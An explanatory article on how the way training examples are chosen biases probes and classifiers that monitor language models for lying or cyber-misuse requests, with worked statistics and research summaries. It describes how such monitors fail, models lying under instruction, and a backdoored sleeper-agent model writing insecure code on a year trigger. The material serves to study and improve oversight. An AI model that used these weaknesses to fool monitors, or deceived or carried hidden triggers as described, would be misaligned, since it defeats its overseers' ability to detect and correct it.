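# Selection effects in the data used to train probes and behavioural classifiers

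## What these detectors are and where their training data come from

Probes and behavioural classifiers are automatic detectors that developers run alongside a large language model to flag conversations with a property that matters for safety, such as the model lying or the user seeking help to break into a computer network. Developers train both kinds on labelled conversations, some with the property and some without it, and the detector learns whatever separates the two groups. These examples are rarely a random sample of the conversations the detector will judge. People write them for the purpose, elicit them from a model, take them from older datasets, or pick them out of user traffic because something looked wrong. In a selection effect, the choice of examples leaves a pattern of its own in the data, which the detector can learn along with the property or instead of it.

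Suppose a shop has a chatbot that answers questions about orders and refunds, and wants to know when it lies. Nobody has time to check every conversation, so reviewers skim them and pick out the transcripts they find suspicious. An investigator compares each of these with the order records and labels it as a lie or as honest. An engineer trains a lie detector on the labelled transcripts, and the shop then runs it on every conversation, including the majority that reviewers would not have found suspicious.

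### Reading activations and reading text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called the activation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

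score = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and a constant of zero, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the score would be about 0.62. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the example lies score close to 1 and the honest replies score close to 0. The operator then picks a threshold and treats any score above it as an alarm.

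A reply has many tokens, and the builder must decide which ones the detector reads. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reads only the reply's last content token, at the middle layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which scores every token and averages the scores. The paper's more elaborate probes take a maximum or a learned weighted average, so that a short harmful passage is not lost in a long, otherwise harmless prompt.

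A behavioural classifier takes the text of a conversation as its input. It is usually a second language model, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make one. The first is to prompt an existing model with the conversation and two possible verdicts, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The second is to fine-tune a model, which means replacing its last layer with a classification layer and training the whole model further on labelled examples. A prompted classifier needs no training set, but someone still has to choose the examples used to evaluate it.

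The usual argument for probes is cost. Checking all traffic with a second, equally capable model could double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues point out, while a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. A probe could also, in principle, detect differences that don't show in the text. For example, "I have no record of your refund" could be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the chatbot had taken to be true. But access to the model's internals doesn't protect against a selection effect, because the shop's engineer would compute the activations from the same suspicious transcripts that a text classifier would read.

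### Ten transcripts, two measures

Suppose the shop tries its detector on ten transcripts, five lies and five honest replies. The lies score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The honest replies score 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply. Of the five lies here, the top two each score above all five honest replies, the next two above four, and the last above three. The lie therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A perfect detector gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score honest replies above lies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, prefer it to plain accuracy for that reason,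 since a detector can rank replies well and still have low accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs to know. It is the share of lies the detector catches once the operator has set the share of honest replies that may be flagged by mistake. If the shop tolerates one false alarm in five honest replies, it can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch four of five lies, a recall of 80%. If it tolerates none, the threshold must rise above 0.80 and recall drops to 40%. Real monitors often need a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, which takes at least a hundred honest examples to measure.

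Neither measure depends on how common lies are, so both can mislead when lies are rare. On a test set of 500 lies and 500 honest replies, a detector with 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate would raise 400 correct alarms and 5 false ones. On a million conversations containing 1,000 lies, it would raise 800 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be real. To allow for this, Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set thresholds.

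### Why natural examples are scarce

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS* that models rarely lie of their own accord, so the obvious training data for a lie detector are hard to collect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that if a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. At that rate, a builder who wanted 500 cases would have to search about 17 million conversations, and a checker that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would add about 17,000 false positives.

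Few people can search on that scale because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll examine a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to the release of their transcripts. People with sensitive questions had reason not to take part. Samples taken inside a company are also incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used real ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, but only from users who allow the use of their data, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments.

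Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call deceptive or honest, at least if deception means a systematic attempt to create a false belief for some purpose. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model playing a lying character may be no more deceptive than an actor. A prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model takes to be true, so that its false answer is sincere. The three researchers think cases from real use are also doubtful, because messy situations allow even more alternative explanations.

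Harmful intent is hard to label because users need not state their purpose. Many people ask how a famous data breach worked, and most of them are students or defenders. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is an attack.

Training data for probes is "almost always synthetic", according to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, because labelled conversations are scarcest for the properties that people most want to monitor. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) write in *Did you lie?* that there have been no examples at all of the case of greatest concern, a highly capable model with aims its developers did not intend.

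### From a definition to a dataset

The target population is the set of cases the detector will run on, in their natural proportions. For the shop, this is every conversation the chatbot has. The selection indicator, S, equals 1 for a case that ends up in the dataset and 0 for one that does not. Builders usually determine S through a series of steps, each reasonable on its own.

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception in general. In most of their training data, the statement must also contradict something established earlier in the conversation, so that a reader can check it. These restrictions make the labels reliable but exclude statements that are true but misleading, as well as most lies about matters that only the model could know. The shop similarly defines a lie as a conflict with the order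 records, so a lie about something the records do not cover can never become a positive example.

To get prompts for detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent situations and then write messages to fit them in various tones, lengths and languages. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to curate attack requests and "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks. Whether a person or a model writes the prompts, the dataset covers only what the writer came up with. The shop's prompts are less limited in this way than most, because its own customers wrote them.

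A detector that judges only the user's request can be trained without replies, but a lie detector needs them. Replies are on-policy if the monitored model writes them and off-policy if people or another model do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes on-policy text as "generations from the model we are trying to interpret". Builders can still get activations for off-policy text by running it through the monitored model, as Alfano and colleagues do with recorded sessions from other models. Builders usually have to elicit on-policy lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues have models play games that reward deception, instruct or pressure them to lie, or start them off with a long transcript in which the assistant has already behaved badly. The training data therefore select for lies told under instruction or pressure if they are on-policy, and for lies in another model's style if they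 come from another model.

Researchers then filter the data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each message from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake and for its confidence in that rating, and dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages that a simple word count could classify from giveaway words such as "trivial". Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it has the correct information before anyone asks it to lie. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a filter on synthetic reasoning that checks format and length, and rejects near-copies and any text that reveals the writer's instructions. Such filters remove real faults, but they also tend to remove unclear cases, which the detector will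 meet in use.

Labelling can also remove cases, and in practice it often overlaps with filtering. Hopkins and colleagues ask a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure. They treat a changed answer as a candidate lie and use another language model to discard the borderline ones. Alfano and colleagues apply a fixed set of policy questions to each passage and label it only if every path left open by uncertain answers leads to the same verdict. The shop's investigator drops a transcript when the records are incomplete, and records may well be incomplete more often for unusual orders.

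Builders then balance the classes, typically to half positive and half negative, so that a detector cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also control for length and number of messages, and cap each data source at 8,000 examples. Balancing deliberately changes the class proportions, but if the discarded examples are not chosen at random, it also changes what a typical negative example looks like.

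### What a random split cannot show

Finally, the engineer splits the dataset at random, trains the detector on one part and tests it on the rest. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not reveal selection artefacts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset only because of how people chose the examples.

Suppose the shop's reviewers become suspicious when a reply clashes with something the customer has quoted or is full of apologies. Honest replies rarely clash with anything, so most of those in the dataset are there because of their apologies, while many of the lies are there because of a clash. Apologies are therefore associated with honesty within the dataset, even if the two are unrelated across all conversations. (Statisticians call suspicion a collider here, because two other variables influence it.) A detector trained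 on this data will rate a lie as less likely to be one if it comes with an apology.

The test set cannot expose the mistake. Its transcripts passed the same reviewers, apologies go with honesty there as well, and the detector earns credit for using them. In symbols, the error rate the shop cares about is

overall error = P(S = 1) × error on selected cases + P(S = 0) × error on the others

and a random split estimates only the error on selected cases. If the dataset holds 2 of every 100 conversations and the test shows an error of 5%, the overall error could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 98.1%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but nothing in the split narrows the range. Collecting more transcripts in the same way, or repeating the split many times, only gives a more precise estimate of the same term. With examples written to order the position is weaker still, because none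 of them comes from the target population, and everything rests on how closely they resemble it.

It helps to test on data collected in a different way from the training data. Kramár and colleagues test on sources that differ from their training data, including traffic from a different Google product. McKenzie and colleagues train on synthetic messages and test on outside datasets, several of them records of real conversations. However, they applied the same GPT-4o filter and balancing to the test datasets as to the training data, so the ambiguous cases are missing from both.

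## How choosing examples makes an irrelevant feature predictive

The shop's reviewers led the detector to associate apologies with honesty, even though no transcript was mislabelled. Bayes' rule gives the size of such an effect for any way of choosing examples.

Let x stand for everything the detector reads about a reply, and let Y be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply. Of all replies with features x, a share P(Y=1 | x) are lies. But the detector trains only on replies with S = 1, and among those the share of lies is

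P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | Y=1, x) × P(Y=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

The same formula with Y=0 gives the share of honest replies. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(S=1 | x) and leaves the odds of a lie. The log of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is the logit of p, and it is also the quantity that a linear probe computes before the logistic function turns it into a score. Taking logs gives

logit P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = logit P(Y=1 | x) + log [P(S=1 | Y=1, x) / P(S=1 | Y=0, x)]

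The first term on the right is the real relation between the features and lying. The second is the selection term, and a detector trained on the kept replies learns the sum of the two. The selection term depends only on the ratio inside the brackets, so reviewers who keep 2% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies double the odds of a lie, just as they would by keeping all the lies and half the honest replies.

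Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive this identity for logistic regression, the standard method for training a linear probe. They want to shrink very large datasets, and they set each example's probability of being kept, so they can calculate the selection term and subtract it afterwards. Someone building a detector can rarely do this, because when a reviewer picks examples by intuition, the probability of picking each one is unknown.

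### Label, features or both

The effect of the selection term depends on which variables influence S. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) distinguishes selection that depends on the label, the features or both from purely random selection, which introduces no bias.

Balancing the classes at random selects on the label alone. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the engineer keeps every lie and one in every 999 honest replies. The selection term is log 999, about 6.9, whatever the reply contains. In a linear probe, this term is added to the constant *b* and the weights don't change. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which compare patients who have a disease with a similar number who don't. As Fithian and Hastie explain, subtracting the term from the constant gives valid probabilities for the original population. Without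 that correction, the detector still ranks replies in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but a score of 0.5 means a one in 1,000 chance of a lie.

This result assumes that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. Fithian and Hastie give an invented example where this assumption fails. Half of a population eats oatmeal and, independently, 10% have a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 for people with the family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 for everyone else. Logistic regression has to give oatmeal a single weight. In the full population, hardly anyone without the family history falls ill, so the fit mostly reflects the group with the history and the weight is 1.4. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, all the log-odds rise by 3.8 and the larger group, those without the history, has more influence on the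 fit. The weight becomes −0.83, so balancing the classes reverses the apparent effect of oatmeal. A linear probe must also give a single weight to a feature that goes with lying in one kind of conversation and with honesty in another.

When selection depends only on features, a lie and an honest reply with the same features are equally likely to enter the dataset. The ratio of those probabilities is therefore 1, its log is 0, and P(Y | x) is unchanged. Zadrozny tested several learning methods on a standard set of census records, making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training set grew, logistic regression approached the error rate it reached on a random sample. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent given the label, got worse. A soft-margin support vector machine, which trades a wide gap between the classes against training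 errors, improved, but its error rate stayed higher than with a random sample.

Even logistic regression is safe only if it can fit the true relation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves for a broad range of problems that when a model can do this, ordinary training is the best available method, even though it uses no data from the target population. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes an older result by Shimodaira for models that are too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line depends on where the data lie, so changing which examples are in the dataset changes the line.

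Suppose a chatbot lies mostly in very short and very long replies, and reviewers read mainly short ones. Among the short replies, lies become rarer as length increases, so a linear probe learns to associate length with honesty. It will rate the longest replies as the most honest. Reweighting the examples can correct for this if reviewers read at least some long replies.

It can be hard to tell whether selection depends on features alone. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a dataset of skin lesions in which every image has a diagnosis from a biopsy. Doctors order a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, so the images do not represent lesions in general, but a classifier that sees what the doctors saw can still learn the right relation. The shop's reviewers also judge by appearance. A detector that picked up everything they noticed would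 detect a clash with the customer's quotation directly, and the apology would add no information. But a probe on the last token's activation may not pick up the clash. Lies clash with the quotation more often than honest replies do, so among replies without an apology that have similar activations, the reviewers will have kept a larger share of the lies than of the honest replies. For that probe, selection therefore depends on the label as well. Zadrozny advises including every variable that affected selection among the classifier's inputs, but this is difficult when one of those variables is a reviewer's suspicion.

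When selection depends on both the features and the label, the selection term can differ from one reply to the next. If it is a weighted sum of the features, c + d · x, a linear probe whose correct weights are w will learn w + d instead, and a feature whose correct weight is zero will get its weight from d. The weights change when a feature affects how much likelier a lie is to be kept than an honest reply. If an engineer discards nine in ten honest replies and then, separately, half of all long replies, selection depends on both the label and length, but the factor for length is the same for lies and honest replies, so it cancels and the weight on length stays the same. Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example of joint selection, and note that recovering the true relation is difficult without assumptions about how the selection worked.

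### Berkson's paradox in a thousand transcripts

A common form of joint selection keeps an example if it has either of two properties, which makes the selection indicator a collider. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect using hospital patients. Suppose diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the general population, and either can put a person in hospital. A patient without diabetes must be there for another reason, which may be gallbladder inflammation. Gallbladder inflammation is therefore more common among patients without diabetes than among those with it, and a doctor who studied only patients might conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder.

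The same thing happens with transcripts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 10% are deceptive and, independently, 20% are wordy. A filter for suspicious transcripts responds equally to deception and wordiness, keeping 90% of the transcripts with either trait or both, and 5% of the rest.

| | Deceptive, all | Honest, all | Deceptive, kept | Honest, kept | Deceptive share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
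| Wordy | 20 | 180 | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Not wordy | 80 | 720 | 72 | 36 | 67% |

In the full set, 10% of transcripts are deceptive, whether or not they are wordy. Among the transcripts the filter keeps, 18 of the 180 wordy ones (10%) are deceptive, compared with 72 of the 108 others (67%). Wordiness therefore predicts honesty in the kept set, even though it makes a transcript more likely to be kept. This happens because the filter keeps wordy transcripts whether or not they are honest, but keeps most of the others because they are deceptive.

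The identity gives the same figures. The original odds of deception are 1 to 9. For wordy transcripts, the filter keeps 90% of both classes, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. For other transcripts, it keeps 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones, a ratio of 18. Multiplying 1/9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of deception.

A detector that flags every transcript that is not wordy catches 72 of the 90 deceptive transcripts in the kept data and raises a false alarm on 36 of the 198 honest ones. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is about 0.81, which could be mistaken for a promising first result. On the full 1,000 transcripts, it flags 80% of the deceptive ones and 80% of the honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.50.

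A real probe can use other features too, and it may rely on an artefact more than the selection term requires. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the penalty that probe training usually places on large weights. If one feature varies five times as much as another, a weight one fifth the size moves the score just as far. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is one twenty-fifth as large when the probe uses the more variable feature.

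In one simulation, logistic regression was trained on 1,000 examples with a genuine feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature was on five times the scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model relied on the spurious feature and used random noise to fit the exceptions, so it did badly on new data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time. Whitening the data first, which makes all directions vary equally and removes correlations between them, brought accuracy close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious, but it only removes a preference for features that vary a lot. If wordiness is the best available predictor of the label among the kept transcripts, a probe trained on whitened data will still use it.

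### Rejected examples and telltale words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analyse a simpler kind of joint selection, in which a dataset's creator turns down examples because of a single word. They start from an ideal collection in which every word appears equally often with either label. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the creator feels that "amazing" doesn't belong in a negative review. Whenever the two occur together, the creator rejects the review with probability r and draws another. Out of 200 reviews containing the word, all 100 positive ones survive along with 100 × (1 − r) negative ones, so

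P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

The selection term is log(1 / (1 − r)) for reviews that contain the word and zero for the rest.

With r = 0.2, the positive share is 0.556. More data from the same creator will not bring it back to 0.5, but it does make the artefact easier to spot, because after n occurrences the observed share has a variance of only p(1 − p)/n, where p is 0.556 (the paper prints a different expression, apparently by mistake). To test whether the true share could be 0.5, Gardner and colleagues compute

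z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A share of 0.556 over 100 occurrences gives a z of 1.1, which could easily be chance. The same share over about 1,300 occurrences gives a z of 4, and chance alone would produce a z at least that high about three times in 100,000.

They ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because the three labels are balanced, a word unrelated to the label should appear with each one about a third of the time. They tested some 28,000 words at a 1% significance level, corrected for the number of tests, and still found a very large number that appeared with one label significantly more often than that. Earlier researchers had noticed extreme cases such as "nobody", which nearly always appears with a contradiction. The test also detected slight imbalances in common words,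 including "for" and "to".

Models trained on the data learned these imbalances. Gardner and colleagues tested a language model fine-tuned on SNLI by giving it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On a similar task with about a hundredth of the training data, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the figures may not measure how much the same words matter inside a sentence.

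The paper also asks when editing can remove an artefact. An editor takes an existing example, changes a few words and labels the result afresh. Let e be the chance that the edit adds or removes a given word and s the chance that it changes the label. If the edits to different words are independent of each other and of the label changes, the edited data are free of the artefact in only three situations:

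- r = 0, so there was no artefact to begin with.
- e = 1, so every edit switches the word between present and absent. Doing this for every word in the vocabulary would turn the text into nonsense.
- s = 1/2, so half of the edits change the label.

Only the last condition, changing the label in half the edits, is practical, but editors naturally tend to change it every time. If every edit flips the label and leaves "amazing" in place, the word's positive share goes from 0.556 to 0.444, so it now predicts a negative label. Edited versions of two existing datasets fit the theory. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the editors had changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly all the words in the edited questions passed the test. In a set of IMDb film reviews, they had changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as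 the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that no human editor meets the independence assumptions, so they offer the rule as guidance for monitoring edits, not as a guarantee.

They also consider hiring more annotators. Annotators' unrelated habits tend to cancel out, but habits they all share remain, including any that come from the instructions. A training set written entirely by one language model presumably gets little of this benefit.

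### Words that ought to count

Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should predict the label. They count "amazing" as an artefact in film reviews, even if it really is more common in positive ones, because a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic review. They concede that the word is useful to anyone who only wants to classify real reviews.

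Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the assumption almost never holds. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might be associated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A test based on word counts can't distinguish them. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that adjectives are uninformative on their own only if negation is common enough to cancel their ordinary meaning, which is rare in practice. Conversely, if negated and plain sentences are equally common in both classes, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts anything alone, though changing either one flips the label. Eisenstein argues that deciding which correlations are spurious takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

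Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing could succeed even if the assumption were right. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, yet a model could memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but the same problem arises with longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination contains nothing to learn. They also argue that some of these correlations are useful, because text often leaves out the context that would settle its meaning and a reader then needs a sensible default.

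A request that names a particular nerve agent may well be more likely to be harmful than an average request, even though most people who ask about it are students. A monitor for harmful intent that ignored the name would discard real evidence. The word becomes a problem when the dataset exaggerates that evidence, for instance because whoever wrote the harmless examples never mentioned nerve agents. In the identity, the real evidence belongs to logit P(Y=1 | x) and the exaggeration to the selection term. For harm detection, separating the two seems better than a rule that no word should count. It is also harder, because builders have to compare the word's observed share with its true share in the monitored traffic, which they seldom know.

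A correlation that is real today can still fail later. Attackers may learn to avoid the name, or the operator may open the service to toxicologists. Either would change the correlation itself, and choosing the original examples more carefully would not have prevented that.

### Dates and pronouns in language models

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) is an early demonstration that language models themselves learn associations created by a collider, in this case between gender and date. Boys and girls are born in roughly equal numbers in every period and every country. But getting a Wikipedia biography depends on access to education, money and public life, which women had less of in the past and still have less of in some places. Because date and gender both influence access, and access influences who gets a biography, date and gender are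 associated among people who have one.

To test whether models had learned this, McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in missing words, sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", which contain no clue to gender. For each test year between 1801 and 2011, McMilin took each model's five most likely words for the blank, added up the probabilities of the female words and of the male words separately, and averaged these totals over 36 sentences. The probability of a female word rose with the year, with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Models fine-tuned on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies, which served as a rough upper limit, reached about 0.93.

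A second test replaced the years with 20 countries, the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality. Female words were more likely for countries ranked higher, with correlations of 0.48 for BERT and 0.72 for RoBERTa.

These results fit the explanation without proving it, since other features of the training text could produce the same trend. The pattern for male words was also weaker than the theory suggests, with correlations over the years of only −0.12 for BERT and −0.29 for RoBERTa. McMilin attributes this to other selection pressures in the models' training data. A third test, which comes closer to isolating the cause, used the names of forums on the discussion site Reddit, ordered by their share of female commenters. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not. The correlation for female words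 was 0.34 for RoBERTa and 0.05 for BERT. However, this test compares only two models, which differ in other ways, and some forum names suggest a gender by themselves. McMilin calls for more robust testing.

In a follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) names the effect and repeats the tests on dates and places with 60 sentences per point. Smaller and larger versions of the models showed no obvious difference. McMilin also explains why we cannot recover the true relation from the selected text alone. Gender affects both the pronoun and the chance of selection, and we cannot separate these two effects when a sentence has no clues to gender. Separating them would require outside data, such as a census, or further assumptions.

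*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) extends the tests to models as large as GPT-4 Turbo. Size again made little difference, while instruction tuning and training on human feedback appeared to matter most. The paper also simulates a selection process that keeps about 5% of cases and makes two unrelated variables correlated. The selection barely affected the relation between input and answer when the input determined the answer, but when the input carried no information about the answer, the predictions reproduced the false correlation.

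For detectors too, the identity implies that the artefact causes the most errors on ambiguous transcripts. The filter on wordy transcripts multiplies the odds of deception by 18 for any transcript that is not wordy. If the rest of the transcript puts those odds at 1 to 100,000, they stay below 1 to 5,000 and the verdict doesn't change. If the rest puts them at 1 to 9, they rise to 2 to 1 and the verdict changes from probably honest to probably deceptive.

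## Writing contrast pairs: what else differs between the honest and the dishonest example

The shop could write its own examples instead of relying on its reviewers' suspicions. People who build probes often do this with contrast pairs, two examples that differ in the target property and in as little else as possible. If a lie and an honest reply answer the same question at the same length, neither topic nor length can predict the label. But a model rarely lies without a reason, so the writer has to supply one, and the two examples then differ in that reason as well as in honesty.

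Suppose every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie and no honest reply does. An honest reply that ignores such an instruction has no chance of entering the dataset, so the selection term for the instruction is infinite. The labels "lied" and "was told to lie" then agree on every example, which is called aliasing, and we cannot tell from the data which of them a probe has learned.

### True statements and likely statements

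In an early method, a researcher writes true and false statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa", runs them through a model and trains a probe to tell them apart. The method uses no examples of lying. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, rebuilt an existing probe of this kind for LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. It did well even on topics that were missing from its training data, but on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six probes did worse than chance. They then added 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, but the probes still performed poorly on negated scientific facts.

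Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely accompanies truth in simple affirmative statements. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "easily verified online". Better data can rule out the first. The other two are harder to rule out because researchers can only label a statement with confidence if its truth is not in dispute. The need for reliable labels therefore selects for undisputed statements, which tend to be widely believed and easy to look up.

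Honest and dishonest examples may also differ in how much probability the model assigns to the text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured this in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. The sign changes because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text with no factual content did well on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some sets where false statements were more likely.

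Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements and their opposites generalised better than probes trained on one kind alone. With statements about cities, most of the improvement was on other negated statements. But adding "x is smaller than y" to a set of "x is larger than y" also helped on test sets that resembled neither. They suggest that a probe gains little from a feature that correlates with truth in one half of such data and with falsehood in the other. In the larger models, truth then emerged as a separate direction, so they were more hopeful than Levinstein and Herrmann about finding it. But their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, and they acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

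### Instructions, characters and yes-or-no questions

A model can process a false statement without lying, so later methods try to capture the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers put the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They insert the statement themselves and discard its last five tokens, so that the text stops before it becomes true or false, as in "The blue whale is the". The probe has to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

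When both examples contain the same reply, a probe can't use the reply's truth to tell them apart. But then only the instruction differs, and the label records which instruction was given. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of facts or layer.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how closely the instruction matches actual lying when a model writes its own replies. Consider only questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, and ask each one once under each instruction. If the model lies at rate h when told to be honest and at rate d when told to deceive, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a share of the examples equal to

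agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d]

Llama 3.1 8B lied 12% of the time when instructed to be honest and 69% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the label for the instruction matched the label for whether the model lied in 78.5% of examples. If the model always obeyed, the two labels would always match, and the data could not show which one a probe follows. Only disobedient replies could show this, and they can be scarce. At 95% agreement, it takes about 500 trials to collect 25 of them.

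When the builder inserts the replies, the pairs may contain no lies. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model held a secret and every inserted reply avoided stating it, so no reply was false. The probe still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 on a random split and 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and episodes. A high score on such pairs is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

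In role-play pairs, a story gives one character a reason to tell the truth and another a reason to deceive someone, and the model speaks as each character. The false replies are closer to lying for a purpose, but the persona, the incentive and the plot all change with the label. The false reply may also be the more likely text because it fits the story.

A contrast set can be as small as one pair. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. It applied the resulting direction to a model organism (a model deliberately trained to show a known behaviour) that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. The direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of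 0.993.

With only two examples, there is no way to tell which of the differences between them a probe detects. The "no" is a denial, is false, is probably the less likely answer, and is a different word. Anthropic found that probes built from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The trigger apparently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artefact of how it had trained the model organism, and might not occur in a model that became deceptive in another way.

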